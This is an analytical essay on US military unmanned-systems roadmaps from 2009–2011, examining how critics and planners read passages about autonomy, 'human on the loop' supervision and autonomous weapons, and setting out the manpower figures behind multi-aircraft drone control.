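The surviving copy of the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2011) has "Corrected Copy" on its cover. The University of North Texas's library record repeats the label and names the two men who approved the document, Admiral James Winnefeld and Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition. Neither the record nor the roadmap lists the corrections, and no separate list has been found, so what the department changed is unknown. There is no evidence that somebody added the repeated paragraph late to reassure readers, and long official documents often contain the same text twice. The corrections were not thorough, since the list of figures dates a map of drone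 bases 2010 to 2015, while the caption under the map gives 2011 to 2017.

### The MQ-1000

Another scenario is set in the Gulf of Guinea in the 2030s. An American underwater drone detects a remotely operated welding machine next to an oil pipeline and sends an alert. Analysts at a command centre recognise the machine as one that rebels have stolen. The commander sends troops to deal with it, but then learns that a suspect ship is launching a Tipchak, a Russian-designed drone that can carry missiles. Fearing for the troops, the commander launches an aircraft called the MQ-1000. Under rules of engagement "allowing autonomous operation", the MQ-1000 "immediately conducts an air-to-air engagement" and destroys the Tipchak. Special forces then board the ship.

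This is the only attack by an unmanned system in the three scenarios, and it is hard to reconcile with the repeated paragraph. The planners said the scenarios were not requirements, but they also offered them as illustrations of their vision, and the roadmap's timeframe includes the 2030s.

It may matter that the Tipchak has no crew. The planners reserved for humans the choice of individual targets for *lethal* force, and shooting down a drone need not kill anyone. But they also reserved "decisions over the use of force", without the word "lethal", and firing a missile at a drone is a use of force. Their assurance also covers only the foreseeable future, which may not extend to the 2030s, when the scenario is set.

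The planners probably counted the commander's order as human control. The commander launched the MQ-1000 in response to one particular aircraft, a Tipchak, and somebody had written rules that allowed the MQ-1000 to act by itself. If the order was to destroy that Tipchak, a human chose the individual target and left the timing and tactics to the machine. But the scenario does not include such an order, and the commander could equally have sent the MQ-1000 to protect the troops and left it to find the threat. The scenario also does not mention anyone watching the engagement or being able to call it off, so the episode could belong at level 3 or level 4.

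The Air Force's Flight Plan had compared levels of autonomy to rules of engagement. In the scenario the two are the same, since the rules authorise the machine to act. The MQ-1000's software correctly identifies the hostile aircraft, so the scenario does not address what would happen if it was wrong.

### Teams without human oversight

The 2011 roadmap describes "collaborative autonomy" on page 49, one page before it repeats the reassuring paragraph. A team of unmanned systems would share information and coordinate its activities to reach common goals "without human oversight". It says this trend would continue to reduce the human role, with people making strategic decisions for the team and spending less time controlling any single vehicle.

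Much of this coordination would be harmless. Nobody needs to approve how four drones divide up a forest when searching for a missing soldier, for example. But the planners also expected such teams to achieve faster and better synchronised "fire and maneuver" than remotely controlled machines could. In that tactic, part of a force shoots while the rest moves, so these teams would be using weapons.

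A human could choose every target for such a team and let the vehicles decide which of them should fire and from where. This would be consistent with the statement on page 50 and would still save time, but it would limit the team's speed. If six vehicles found ten targets in a few seconds, they would have to wait while a person considered each one. Commanders would lose part of the advantage that the planners described, which would create pressure to let the machines choose the targets. The planners did not discuss this conflict, although the two passages are in the same chapter.

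The roadmap's chart for cooperation between manned and unmanned systems includes an "Unmanned Wingman" and an "Unmanned Scout / ATK" (presumably short for "attack"), but does not indicate who would decide to fire. The Flight Plan's account of the loyal wingman omits this too.

### A supervisor who has stopped paying attention

While arguing for more autonomy, the planners warned that it "can lead to a loss of human attention to vital oversight" where the consequences might be lethal. They also warned of weaker command over parts of the force and of losing the ability to respond to the unexpected. Their example was a volcanic eruption. Nobody can reliably predict at the start where the ash will go, and an autonomous aircraft may have difficulty recognising and avoiding the affected airspace. The planners concluded that commanders might have to restrict autonomy in some operations in order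 to allow it in others.

The warning about attention applies most directly to levels 3 and 4. At level 3 the machine continues even if the operator stops paying attention, whereas at level 1 an inattentive operator does not fire. If the machine is usually right, she has little reason to watch it closely, so a system that performs well in testing could still weaken the supervision it depends on.

Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013) discussed this problem in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, a survey of government plans. They wrote it for MITRE, a research organisation that works for federal agencies. They pointed out that oversight conflicts with using machines to take over dull work, because watching such a machine is itself dull. They suggested that software could help by assessing danger and alerting the operator. That might work for an operator with several screens to watch, but the software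 would then select what she looked at, and she would rely on one program to alert her when she shouldn't trust another.

Grabowski and Rajkowski also wrote of a need for the human to *stay* "on the loop", and supported this with the Flight Plan's sentence about overriding the system. The Air Force had used the phrase to describe a step away from the human's existing role, but four years later these two sympathetic readers used it to describe a safeguard that the military might lose.

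### The companion documents

Grabowski and Rajkowski reviewed more than 100 documents for their survey and found only 14 that discussed autonomy specifically. These included the Flight Plan, the 2011 Roadmap, and the other plans that the services and the Pentagon published around the same time.

The previous edition of the roadmap, from April 2009, described individual vehicles and technologies for most of its 210 pages, and none of its four main chapters was about autonomy. After a survey of readers, officials moved the catalogue of vehicles to a website, and the 2011 edition, about half as long, had a full chapter on autonomy. Grabowski and Rajkowski concluded that before 2011 the military treated autonomy mainly as a quality that a vehicle might have more or less of, and that it became a subject in its own right only in 2011. Their conclusion fits the two editions of the roadmap but fits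 the Flight Plan less well, since the Air Force had already given autonomy its own section and a timetable in 2009.

*Technology Horizons*, a May 2010 report by the Air Force's chief scientist, is the companion closest in spirit to the Flight Plan. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap quoted it prominently because it had called autonomy the "single greatest theme" for future Air Force research. According to the passages that Grabowski and Rajkowski reproduce, the chief scientist expected autonomous systems to allow operations "far faster than possible with human in-the-loop control". That describes a person in the loop as a limit on speed. A supervisor could still be on the loop, but she could not follow events at that pace either.

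The same report acknowledged that highly adaptable systems could enter a nearly infinite number of states, which made them "inherently unverifiable by today's methods". The Air Force's chief scientist thus wanted systems that were too fast for a human to control step by step, even though engineers did not yet know how to check them in advance. If neither kind of control is available, the commander can only decide when and where to use the system.

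The Army was more concerned with workload. In its roadmap for unmanned aircraft from 2010 to 2035, it expected autonomy to give operators less to do, speed up missions and reduce the demand for bandwidth. It also predicted "significant" effects on military structure as the systems became more autonomous. Grabowski and Rajkowski took this as a sign of uncertainty about who could give orders to an autonomous system and whether it could give orders of its own. They raised those questions themselves, and the Army's sentence could equally be about the number of soldiers in a drone unit. According to DefenceTalk's *US Army Roadmap for Unmanned Aircraft Systems 2010-2035*, the Army meant its plan to set "a broad left and right limit" for future development.

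Plans for ground robots were more modest. The *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* of 2011, from the office that managed robots for the Army and Marine Corps, envisioned robotic "mules" that would carry soldiers' loads. It called safety one of the most significant obstacles to autonomous vehicles, which at the time operated only in restricted areas where everyone knew the vehicles' limitations. Before the vehicles could enter crowded cities, engineers would have to improve the software so that robots could "distinguish humans from other objects". A robot that cannot do that cannot tell a combatant from a civilian, which it would need to do before it could lawfully choose its own targets in a city.

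The Navy had raised the question of weapons earlier and more directly. In its 2007 plan for unmanned boats, also among the 14 documents, it expected legal issues to shape the rules of engagement for armed boats and much of the problem of releasing weapons, whether "autonomous or man-in-loop". The Navy was therefore treating both methods as options two years before the Flight Plan, and it expected legal advice to strongly influence the choice between them.

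## The critics' reading: a plan to remove humans

The critics who quoted these documents relied mainly on three sentences. Two are next to each other on page 41 of the *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*. One puts humans "on the loop", and the other predicts AI that makes combat decisions. The third, from the 2011 Roadmap, is about gradually reducing human control. Together, they sound like a plan to take people out of the decision to kill. Journalists quoted the Flight Plan before campaigners did.

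### The first reports, July 2009

Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is sympathetic to the service, picked out "perceive-act" as the key term in the plan. It quoted the prediction that drones able to act "independently with limited or little human input" would greatly shorten decision time, and added that the change depended on advances in technology. Its second report on the launch, *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*, quoted General Fraser's reminder that skilled airmen were "at the heart of these unmanned systems". The magazine had already treated one of the passages about machine decisions as the main news, so critics did not have to search an obscure annex for them.

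*US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047*, on the technology site Engadget, went further. It said the Air Force had described a drone that could fly over a target and, without human intervention, decide whether to attack it. Page 41 does not describe such a drone and makes only a general prediction about decision cycles. The article then quoted the AI sentence correctly except for omitting its first word, "Simultaneously", and reported that people would monitor the drone and be able to override it.

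The article left out the condition that political and military leaders would first have to resolve the legal and ethical questions. The omission made it easy to conclude that the Air Force "plans to have these dudes operational by 2047". The writer also complained, fairly, that the whole thing was extremely vague and gave no details of how the drone would come about, which was a reason not to call it a plan.

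### Noel Sharkey's warning

Noel Sharkey (2011), in *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, used the passage to argue against the weapons. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was writing for the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group. He expected autonomy to arrive in stages, first for flight and then for selecting targets. Although people often said that a human would stay somewhere in the loop for now, he wrote, that role would "shrink to vanishingly small". He quoted both sentences from page 41 as evidence.

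Sharkey cited the right document and page and copied the words accurately, but he left out the first word, "Increasingly". This changed the Air Force's prediction of a growing tendency into a flat statement that humans "will no longer be" in the loop.

Sharkey's explanation of the quotation departs further from the original. He took it to mean that a person would send in an autonomous swarm and "possibly call it off again" if there was radio or satellite contact. The planners had promised that people could override the system instantaneously. Sharkey had some reason to doubt this, since the planners worried about losing their satellite links. But he did not mention the promise, so his readers could not weigh it against his doubts.

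Sharkey was so alarmed because he thought robots could not select targets lawfully. In his view, their sensors could barely tell that something resembled a human. A programmer could write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian precise enough for a computer to apply. His argument therefore depends on the planners being sincere about their aims and badly mistaken about the technology. That position is coherent, and the Flight Plan's claim about completing a combat decision cycle in nanoseconds weakens the planners' credibility.

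A year later, Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, made a stronger claim and offered less evidence for it. Writing in the Red Cross's law journal, he said that the plans of all the US forces had made clear "the desire and intention to develop and use autonomous battlefield robots", and that fulfilment of the plans "to take the human out of the control loop" was "well underway". He did not quote either the Flight Plan or the 2011 Roadmap. He cited his own 2008 article for the claim that the end goal was a network of robots that would find and destroy targets by themselves. That article predates the Flight Plan, so it cannot show what the Air Force meant in 2009.

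Whether Sharkey was right depends on what he meant by "the control loop". He was right if he meant flying and navigation, because Predators and Reapers already flew parts of their missions on autopilot. But if he meant the decision to attack a target, he gave no example of an American drone that attacked without a human making that decision. He had also written that people controlled both the flight and the weapons of every armed robot then in use, which suggests he treated the two as a single loop.

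In a footnote, he acknowledged that the Pentagon's 2009 roadmap gave "a touch of the hat" to possible ethical issues, but objected that it proposed no detailed studies of the law. The same objection applies fairly well to the Flight Plan, which called for an ethical debate but assigned nobody to hold it. But that call appears directly below the paragraph he had quoted the year before.

### *Losing Humanity* and the wider campaign

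*Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called on 19 November 2012 for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. It described official intentions more carefully than Sharkey had. According to its summary, officials generally promised that people would keep "some level of supervision" when lethal force was used, but many of them worded their promises so loosely that machines might eventually be allowed to choose for themselves. Human Rights Watch also wrote that several countries, most notably the United States, were close to producing the technology for complete autonomy and had a "strong interest" in achieving it.

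Human Rights Watch did not arrive at this reading entirely independently. It had interviewed Sharkey by telephone that September and used the interview to explain what a robot is. He also appeared in the video that accompanied the report.

The next day, Robohub's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an article on a robotics website about the report, listed the quotations. They included the 2011 Roadmap's sentence about human control and both sentences from page 41, with "Increasingly" restored. The wording matches the originals. Robohub also quoted the Army and the Navy. The Army had "an ultimate goal of full autonomy". The Navy had written that, "while admittedly futuristic in vision", one could imagine underwater vehicles that found, identified and destroyed an enemy autonomously. Robohub gave no title or page for either quotation.

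Robohub concluded that the excerpts showed "a clear governmental interest" in depending less on humans, with autonomous decisions as the final goal. But it credited the roadmaps with questioning the legal, ethical and political effects of lethal autonomous systems. It did not say which roadmap it was quoting on this point, and the quoted words are not from the Flight Plan's section on autonomy.

On a slide in a January talk, Sharkey (2013) reduced the Flight Plan to "Man-in-the-loop progresses to Man-on-the-loop". The plan uses "man in the loop" for one pilot flying several aircraft on basic missions, and "man on the loop" for supervisory control. The slide's sequence is a reasonable summary of the direction the Air Force described. But the slide doesn't show which functions would change, and Sharkey soon asked in the same talk whether "we" would entirely automate warfare.

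The Pentagon issued its first public policy on autonomous weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. In *US* (2013), an April press release, Human Rights Watch said the policy required a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force, "for now". Steve Goose, the director of its arms division, said the policy showed that the United States shared the organisation's concern about the danger to civilians.

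Later campaign texts relied less on the roadmaps. A chapter on the state of the debate in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) used machines as evidence instead. These included the X-47B, an unarmed American drone that had landed on an aircraft carrier by itself, and a South Korean sentry robot that could identify and shoot people but needed a human to order it to fire. For government spending on such technology, the chapter referred readers back to *Losing Humanity*.

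The Flight Plan had also stopped being current. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), dated 17 February, states that it supersedes the plan. The "on the loop" sentence is still good evidence of what the Air Force thought in 2009, but not of what it plans now.

The latest quotation found so far is by Galdorisi (2021), who is not a critic. *Rise of Autonomous Vehicles Impact on Maritime Ops* quotes the sentence about gradually reducing human control to show that the Pentagon had "singled out the need" for more autonomy, and attributes the sentence to the roadmap for 2013 to 2038. The sentence is in the 2011 Roadmap, so either the later roadmap repeated it or Galdorisi named the wrong edition. He read it much as Robohub had, as a statement of what the department wanted, but he did not share Robohub's alarm.

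| Author and date | Words quoted | Limiting conditions reported | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air & Space Forces Magazine, July 2009 | "perceive-act"; "independently with limited or little human input" | The need for advances in technology | Drones will shorten the OODA loop |
| Engadget, July 2009 | The AI sentence, without "Simultaneously" | Human monitoring and override, but not the need for leaders to resolve legal and ethical questions | The Air Force plans to have such drones by 2047 |
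| Sharkey, autumn 2011 | Both sentences from page 41, without "Increasingly" | Only the mention of "legal and policy constraints" inside the quotation | The human role will almost vanish |
| Sharkey, 2012 | None; he summarised the plans | A footnote on ethics in the Pentagon's 2009 roadmap | Removal of the human is "well underway" |
| Human Rights Watch, November 2012 (summary) | None; it described officials' statements | The promise of some supervision | Officials leave open the possibility of lethal decisions by robots |
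| Robohub, November 2012 | The 2011 Roadmap's sentence and both sentences from page 41 | Unresolved legal, ethical and political questions, but not the override | The final goal is autonomous decision making |
| Sharkey, January 2013 | "Man-in-the-loop" and "Man-on-the-loop" | None on the slide | One progresses to the other |

### What the critics have on their side

The critics can point to several passages. After setting out its conditions, the US Air Force described "a potential path to this full autonomy", and the last steps on that path were meant "to achieve the potential of a fully autonomous system". The planners expected trust in the machines to grow gradually until it approached the trust placed in humans who carried out missions. A critic can reasonably say that the plan aimed at full autonomy, that each step would look small to the people who approved it, and that by the last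 step they would be used to letting the machine decide.

The planners also wrote about law and ethics as tasks to finish along the way. They raised the question of whether machines should have lethal authority at all, then moved directly to what should follow if the answer was yes. The Department of Defense was blunter in 2011, when it wrote that it "must continue to pursue technologies and policies" that would introduce more autonomy. This treats policy as a means of getting autonomy, like better software. In the next sentence the department told officials to be mindful of policy and public opinion, so it cannot have regarded policy only as something to change. But these passages are some evidence for the critics' view that the rules would be changed to suit the machines.

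Sharkey also worried about timing. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A robot that can find people but carries no weapon may escape that check, because it is not yet a weapon. He argued that arming the robot is fairly simple once the rest of the technology is in place, as it was for the Predator in 2001. Lawyers would then review the weapon only after the military had paid for it, so he wanted legal advice early enough to stop a costly programme.

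He could have added that, in the Flight Plan, the US Air Force expected its most extreme aircraft, such as hypersonic ones and those that would stay up for very long periods, to "demand high levels of autonomy". These belonged to a group of specialised drones that the planners thought would probably be developed in secret. The planners wanted an ethical debate in the near term, but secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to debate these aircraft.

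Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but agreed that oversight would not be effective if the operator was "merely a rubber stamp". On this definition, moving humans from "in" to "on" the loop removes them only if they lose the time or information they need to stop an attack, which could happen with a decision cycle measured in microseconds.

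Sharkey used the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels that overstate what a machine does. He borrowed it from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had complained about researchers calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" when they only hoped it would understand. Sharkey's example was a proposed robot with a variable for guilt, a number that rose with each ethical violation and disabled the weapon when it reached a limit. He compared this to a thermostat. "On the loop" is open to the same objection because it sounds like supervision whether or not the person could prevent anything.

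Perhaps the hardest argument for planners to answer was that competition could defeat even honest promises. Sharkey asked what would stop a state, "regardless of current intentions", from using these weapons if it was losing a war to another state that had them. The Air Force had justified the perceive-act line in much the same way, by pointing to opponents who wanted to automate their own drones. If American planners thought they would have to match an enemy's speed, their promise to keep humans in control might last only until the enemy broke a similar promise.

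Even so, the critics read too much into "full autonomy". The planners used the term mainly for software that was not confined to rules written in advance. They also called reliable communication between an aircraft and its control station "an important step toward full autonomy", and the US Air Force wanted that communication for command and control as well as for sending back imagery. Improving the link to controllers would be an odd step toward full autonomy if the term simply meant drones without controllers.

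### Did they quote selectively?

The Flight Plan contains two main safeguards. Leaders would have to decide whether to authorise lethal decisions by machines, and people would be able to override the machines during a mission. Engadget reported only the override, and Robohub reported only the unresolved legal and ethical questions. Sharkey reported neither safeguard in 2011, although both are on the page he cited.

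Sharkey's omission of the Flight Plan's next paragraph changes the meaning of the quotation. He introduced it by saying that human control over targets and lethal force was "all set to change". The omitted paragraph makes that change depend on a decision that nobody had made. A reader who saw both paragraphs might still have been alarmed, but would have known that the matter was undecided. Sharkey could not quote everything in a short article, but one more sentence would have been enough to mention the condition.

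The quotations are less misleading than they might have been, because the AI sentence states some of its own limits and all three writers kept them. It says the machines would act "within legal and policy constraints" and "without necessarily requiring" human input. The missing paragraph would not have refuted the prediction, because it concerns what leaders would have to authorise, not whether the technology would work.

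I think Robohub's more serious omission is a paragraph, printed twice in the 2011 Roadmap, that kept decisions about force under human control for the foreseeable future. Robohub quoted the vision from page 3 of the same document but left out this paragraph, which is evidence against the idea of a "final goal".

Human Rights Watch came closer to the Roadmap's position. Its summary describes officials as promising "some level of supervision", which is weaker than the Roadmap's promise of human control over both the use of force and the choice of targets, but it was summarizing many officials' statements rather than one document. It was also right that such statements did not rule out removing human control later, since the Roadmap promised that control only "for the foreseeable future".

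Defenders of the weapons also quoted selectively. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war who replied to Human Rights Watch, dismissed "robot wars" as "pure science fiction". He quoted a Pentagon task force that said the true value of these systems was to extend human capability, not to replace humans directly. The quotation fairly represents the task force's view, but it does not establish what the Air Force had meant three years earlier. It also does not rule out autonomous targeting, since a drone can extend a pilot's reach while selecting its own targets.

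### Foreseen, wanted or decided

Critics who say that the military planned to remove humans may mean that it foresaw autonomous attacks, that it wanted them, or that it had decided on them, and each claim needs different evidence.

There is very good evidence that planners foresaw autonomous weapons. The Air Force predicted that AI would make combat decisions and put automatic target engagement in its timetable. In a sentence about underwater vehicles, the Navy could "conceive of" an autonomous attack and admitted that the idea was futuristic. Robohub included that sentence in a list of official goals, but on its own it is only a forecast.

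It is harder to tell whether they wanted such attacks. They plainly wanted more autonomy. The Air Force called the perceive-act line critical, and the Pentagon called reduced human control a goal. The Army's "ultimate goal of full autonomy" is the strongest wording, although Robohub's excerpt doesn't show whether the Army meant robots that drive or robots that shoot. The evidence suggests that the Air Force wanted at least the ability to carry out such attacks. It wanted crewed aircraft available in case leaders lacked the political will to use autonomous strikes, which makes sense only if it hoped to have such strikes as an option. But a military can want an option it hopes never to use, such as nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's phrase "strong interest" fits this evidence well. In Sharkey's phrase, "desire and intention to develop and use", the evidence supports "develop" better than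 "use".

None of the quoted passages shows that anyone had decided to remove humans from lethal decisions. The Air Force had left that decision to political and military leaders. The campaigners themselves said the 2012 policy required a human in the loop for lethal force, even if only "for now". If they were right, the Pentagon cannot already have decided to remove humans. But Sharkey went from the roadmaps' goals to the "fulfilment of these plans" within two sentences, and Engadget presented a prediction for 2047 as a delivery date.

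He did not need to go that far. Human Rights Watch asked for a preemptive ban, which is meant to come before governments have made up their minds. To argue for one, it was enough to show that militaries foresaw these weapons, had reasons to want them and had not ruled them out. Evidence that the Pentagon had already decided would have made the campaign more urgent but much less likely to succeed.

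## The planners' reading: fewer operators, with humans in command

When Air Force officers presented the Flight Plan at the Pentagon on 23 July 2009, they spoke mostly about how long drones could stay over one place and what other jobs they might do. Reporters recorded them saying very little about who would decide to fire. The planners saw "on the loop" mainly as an answer to a shortage of pilots. Software would take over much of the steering, watching and sorting, and people would keep the decision to kill unless their leaders decided otherwise.

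### What the officers said at the launch

General Fraser, the vice chief of staff, told reporters that the systems were unmanned in name only and that airmen were "involved in every step of the process", Gilmore reported. Fraser was not clearly promising to keep people in the loop, because he was describing the work of 2009 rather than the force of 2047, and his examples included maintenance personnel, who have no say in targeting, as well as pilots.

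Deptula said drones could stay over an area for a long time, and "that's where a person in an aircraft becomes a limitation". Colonel Mathewson, who directed the drone task force, made a similar point. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he called the ground station a "1-G cockpit" (1 g is ordinary gravity) in which he could "always have a fresh crew". These reasons for taking the pilot out of the aircraft don't justify removing her from the decision.

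The written plan is less clear-cut. In the second of its ten assumptions, the U.S. Air Force called drones compelling wherever human physiology limits a mission, and gave three examples: persistence, contaminated environments and "speed of reaction". Moving the pilot to the ground deals with the first two but not the third, because a pilot reacts no faster on the ground and the satellite link adds a delay. Only software that reacts in the pilot's place would be quicker. Mathewson's slide included the assumption but not the examples, so it omitted speed of reaction, the one that bears on decisions.

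### What they said about weapons

At the launch, Deptula said that drones would certainly deliver weapons in future, but that no unmanned aircraft could yet match a pilot's awareness in a sky full of enemy aircraft or ability to turn information into action, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. "At some day, we might be able to," he added, "but until then, we'll still have manned aircraft." In a CNN (2009) report from the same day, he warned that some existing drones would "start falling from the sky like rain" in a high-threat environment.

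These remarks are modest about the technology, but their reason for keeping pilots is technical, not legal or moral, and would disappear if engineers solved the problem of awareness. Deep Blue Horizon's *Last Man Flying* (2009), a blog's copy of a Defense News story, includes his December 2009 comment that totally autonomous combat planes were many years away. That comment was likewise about the state of the technology, a forecast that did not rule such aircraft out.

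Deptula was firmer after he retired. In an interview published in Williams (2023), *The Drone Campaign Against Al Qaeda and ISIS*, he complained that the usual terms for these aircraft misled people. He said there was "nothing autonomous about weapons employment" from a Predator or Reaper, because a pilot flew it "with a human in the loop". He also said that operating one orbit and analyzing what it collected took about 200 people. The interview is good evidence about those two aircraft, but the sentences that alarmed the critics were about later ones.

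The statement that fits the planners' reading least well comes from *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a lecture by Colonel Christopher Coombs at the National Museum of the US Air Force, apparently given around the end of February 2010. Coombs ran the office that bought Predators and Reapers. He presented the Flight Plan much as Deptula had, with the same emphasis on persistence. But he also said that air forces had once needed thousands of aircraft to destroy a single target, while one crew could now engage several. He expected this evolution to lead to "a swarm-like autonomous, remotely-directed man-out-of-the-loop capability".

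Coombs was talking about destroying targets, so it is hard to apply the phrase only to flying. But a swarm that somebody directs remotely still has a human in charge in some sense, and Coombs may have meant only that nobody would control the individual aircraft. That is a charitable interpretation of an officer who chose a stronger phrase than "on the loop" for a public audience, and he may have meant what he said. However, he was responsible for buying the aircraft, not for deciding when they could fire.

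### Twenty-seven pilots for one patrol

The Air Force measured its drone operations in combat air patrols. One patrol is an orbit that the service keeps filled day and night, so it takes several aircraft and many crews. Deptula showed reporters that Predator and Reaper patrols had risen from 5 in 2004 to 38 in 2009. According to Coombs, the official programme had called for 21 Predator patrols by 2010. Commanders' requests then raised the goal to 50 by the end of 2011, and to 65 shortly after.

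Isherwood reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2009 the Air Force expected to train more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots. That September, it graduated its first eight drone pilots who had skipped traditional pilot training. Isherwood put the whole drone force at more than 15,000 people by 2010, including sensor operators, intelligence coordinators and maintainers.

By 2011 the Department of Defense was reporting that 65 patrols required 1,750 pilots from the active force, the National Guard and the reserves, or about 27 per patrol. The president's 2011 budget set out about $31 billion for unmanned aircraft over five years, but budgets were limiting how many people the services could employ, so the Pentagon could buy more drones than it could easily crew.

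The figure of 27 is much higher than Mathewson's from two years earlier. His slides assumed ten pilots per patrol, or about eleven counting pilots for aircraft in transit. At that rate, 65 patrols would need roughly 740 pilots. The 2011 Roadmap does not explain the difference. The larger total may include instructors, part-time reservists and the crews who handled take-offs and landings near the war zone. If so, letting one pilot fly several aircraft would have reduced only part of the 1,750.

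General Schwartz, the chief of staff, said in 2010 that the trend "cannot continue indefinitely". He wanted automation to reduce the manpower needed "both to operate and to process the backend data stream". "Operate" could include firing a missile, but Schwartz was trying to save labour, and firing takes very little of it, as the long hunt for Zarqawi had shown.

### One pilot for several aircraft

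The planners' main answer to the shortage was multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot controls several drones at once. The Air Force was already testing it at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and the Flight Plan called for an improved version in Predator and Reaper ground stations by the last quarter of fiscal 2010. Schwartz endorsed multi-aircraft control when the Air Force announced the plan.

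Mathewson explained the idea by comparing two harbours. In a conventional harbour, each crane needed four operators. In an automated one, a single operator controlled six cranes, with satellite positioning and software doing most of the work, which Mathewson counted as a 24-fold increase in efficiency. The comparison fits a drone flying to its patrol area, which follows a known route as a crane does, much better than it fits a drone following a suspect through a market.

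He then applied the idea to 50 Reaper patrols:

| Arrangement | Pilots for patrols | Extra pilots for transit | Pilots who monitor automated missions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system, 2011 | 500 | 70 | 0 | 570 |
| Multi-aircraft control, 2012 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Multi-aircraft control with half the patrols automated, no date | 125 | 0 | 25 | 150 |

The slide gives the savings as 56% and 64%. The first figure is correct, but reducing the number of pilots from 570 to 150 would save 74%.

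Transit is the easiest part of a mission for one crew to control several aircraft, since there is usually little to do and nothing to attack. If, to use invented figures, transit took up 30% of all crew hours and multi-aircraft control cut those hours by 40%, the saving would be 12% of all crew hours. That would be useful, but it would not solve a shortage of the size Schwartz described.

In Mathewson's figures, the change from 570 pilots to 250 saves 320, only 70 of whom had been flying aircraft in transit. The others had been flying patrols, where an armed Reaper might find something to attack. The manpower argument therefore affects the people who would use weapons, even though it is not about weapons. A pilot with two patrols could still approve every shot, but she would be responsible for another aircraft at the same time. The slide includes "surge capacity", which may mean room for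 more pilots to take over when several aircraft needed attention at once.

The third arrangement comes closest to a human on the loop. It has a total of 25 pilots, across all shifts, to monitor 25 automated patrols. The existing system needed ten pilots to keep one at the controls around the clock. If the monitors worked the same shifts, only two or three would be on duty at any time, each responsible for about ten patrols.

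CNN told viewers that about half the patrols would eventually be fully automated and "need no pilots". That was wrong because Mathewson had kept 25 pilots to monitor them. The slide does not specify what a monitor would do if one of her aircraft found a target. She might take control of the aircraft, pass it to another pilot, or watch the software deal with the target.

### Other reasons for autonomy

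The planners also wanted autonomy for reasons besides the shortage of pilots, and some of these come closer to the decision to fire.

| Reason | What software would do | Does it reach weapons release? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few pilots | Fly, navigate and share one pilot among several aircraft | Not directly, because firing takes little time |
| Scarce bandwidth | Process images on board and send only the important ones | No, though the operator sees less |
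| Unwatched video | Find people, vehicles and possible threats | Indirectly, because it affects which targets a human considers |
| Jammed or lost links | Continue the mission without instructions | Yes, if the mission is an attack |
| Faster decisions | Shorten the time between seeing and acting | Yes, if the decision is whether to attack |

Saving bandwidth is the weakest reason to automate firing. The Department of Defense estimated that a drone's video used about ten times as much bandwidth as the signals that controlled it, so most of the saving would come from sending less video. A command to fire is a very small message, and letting software make that decision would free almost no capacity.

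Crews watched most drone video live, but the military then stored it without fully analysing it. Coombs repeated a warning from the chief of staff that the Air Force would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in the data". General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in 2010 that it was a waste of manpower for analysts to sit in front of "Death TV" for hours, looking for a single target or for some action that "makes it a valid target".

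Cartwright was talking about analysts, not the people who fire. But if software determined what makes someone a valid target, a pilot who approved the strike would be relying on the software, as she would with face recognition. The 2011 Roadmap quotes the design researcher Donald Norman's warning that automated help does not simply make people better at a task but "changes the nature of the task itself".

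Lost links could be a problem even without enemy interference. Isherwood pointed out that Predators and Reapers relied on a frequency band that gave drone control low priority, so the Air Force could not be sure of access. A surveillance drone that loses its link can keep filming until contact returns. An armed drone can do the same or fly home, so lost links are a reason to let it release weapons on its own only if commanders want the attack to go ahead without contact.

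Saving two seconds matters little when a drone is photographing a road but a great deal when it is fighting another aircraft, so the case for speed points toward combat. The Flight Plan predicted that one pilot would direct a swarm of many aircraft in a "focused, relentless, and scaled attack". Multi-aircraft control would then be a way to attack as well as a way to use fewer pilots during transit.

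### The case for the planners

The best evidence for the planners' reading is that they treated supervision as something they had to build. The Air Force expected robust command and control to create the capability for a "man on the loop", and its immediate tasks included protected communications for the Predator and Reaper, due by fiscal 2014. It also considered automation useful only "with a clear and effective user interface". Planners would have had little reason to ask for such an interface if they had simply wanted to get rid of human controllers.

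The department's 2011 account of the operator's role fits this reading well. It wanted autonomy to let an operator "work the mission" instead of working the system, and to let people concentrate on the decisions where they were most needed. The pilot of an armed drone, for example, could give more attention to the decision to fire if they no longer had to hold the aircraft steady. The department also wrote that giving software authority over decisions was "a matter of high rigor", which people would have to examine in the context of particular units and operations. It expected autonomy to relieve operators first of "mundane and noncritical processes".

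Both documents also expressly reserved lethal authority. The Flight Plan left it to political and military leaders, and the 2011 Roadmap kept it under human control for the foreseeable future. Together with the manpower figures, these conditions reasonably support the conclusion that the planners wanted fewer people to fly more aircraft and had not asked anyone to give up the decision to kill. The conditions are better evidence of what the planners meant than the later task-force report that Michael Schmitt quoted in their defence.

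### What a shortage of pilots cannot explain

Critics reply that the need to save manpower does not by itself explain automatic target engagement, which the Air Force put in the last phase of the Flight Plan. A service could automate take-off, transit, surveillance and most of the analysis, keep one person to approve each shot, and still save nearly all the labour that worried Schwartz.

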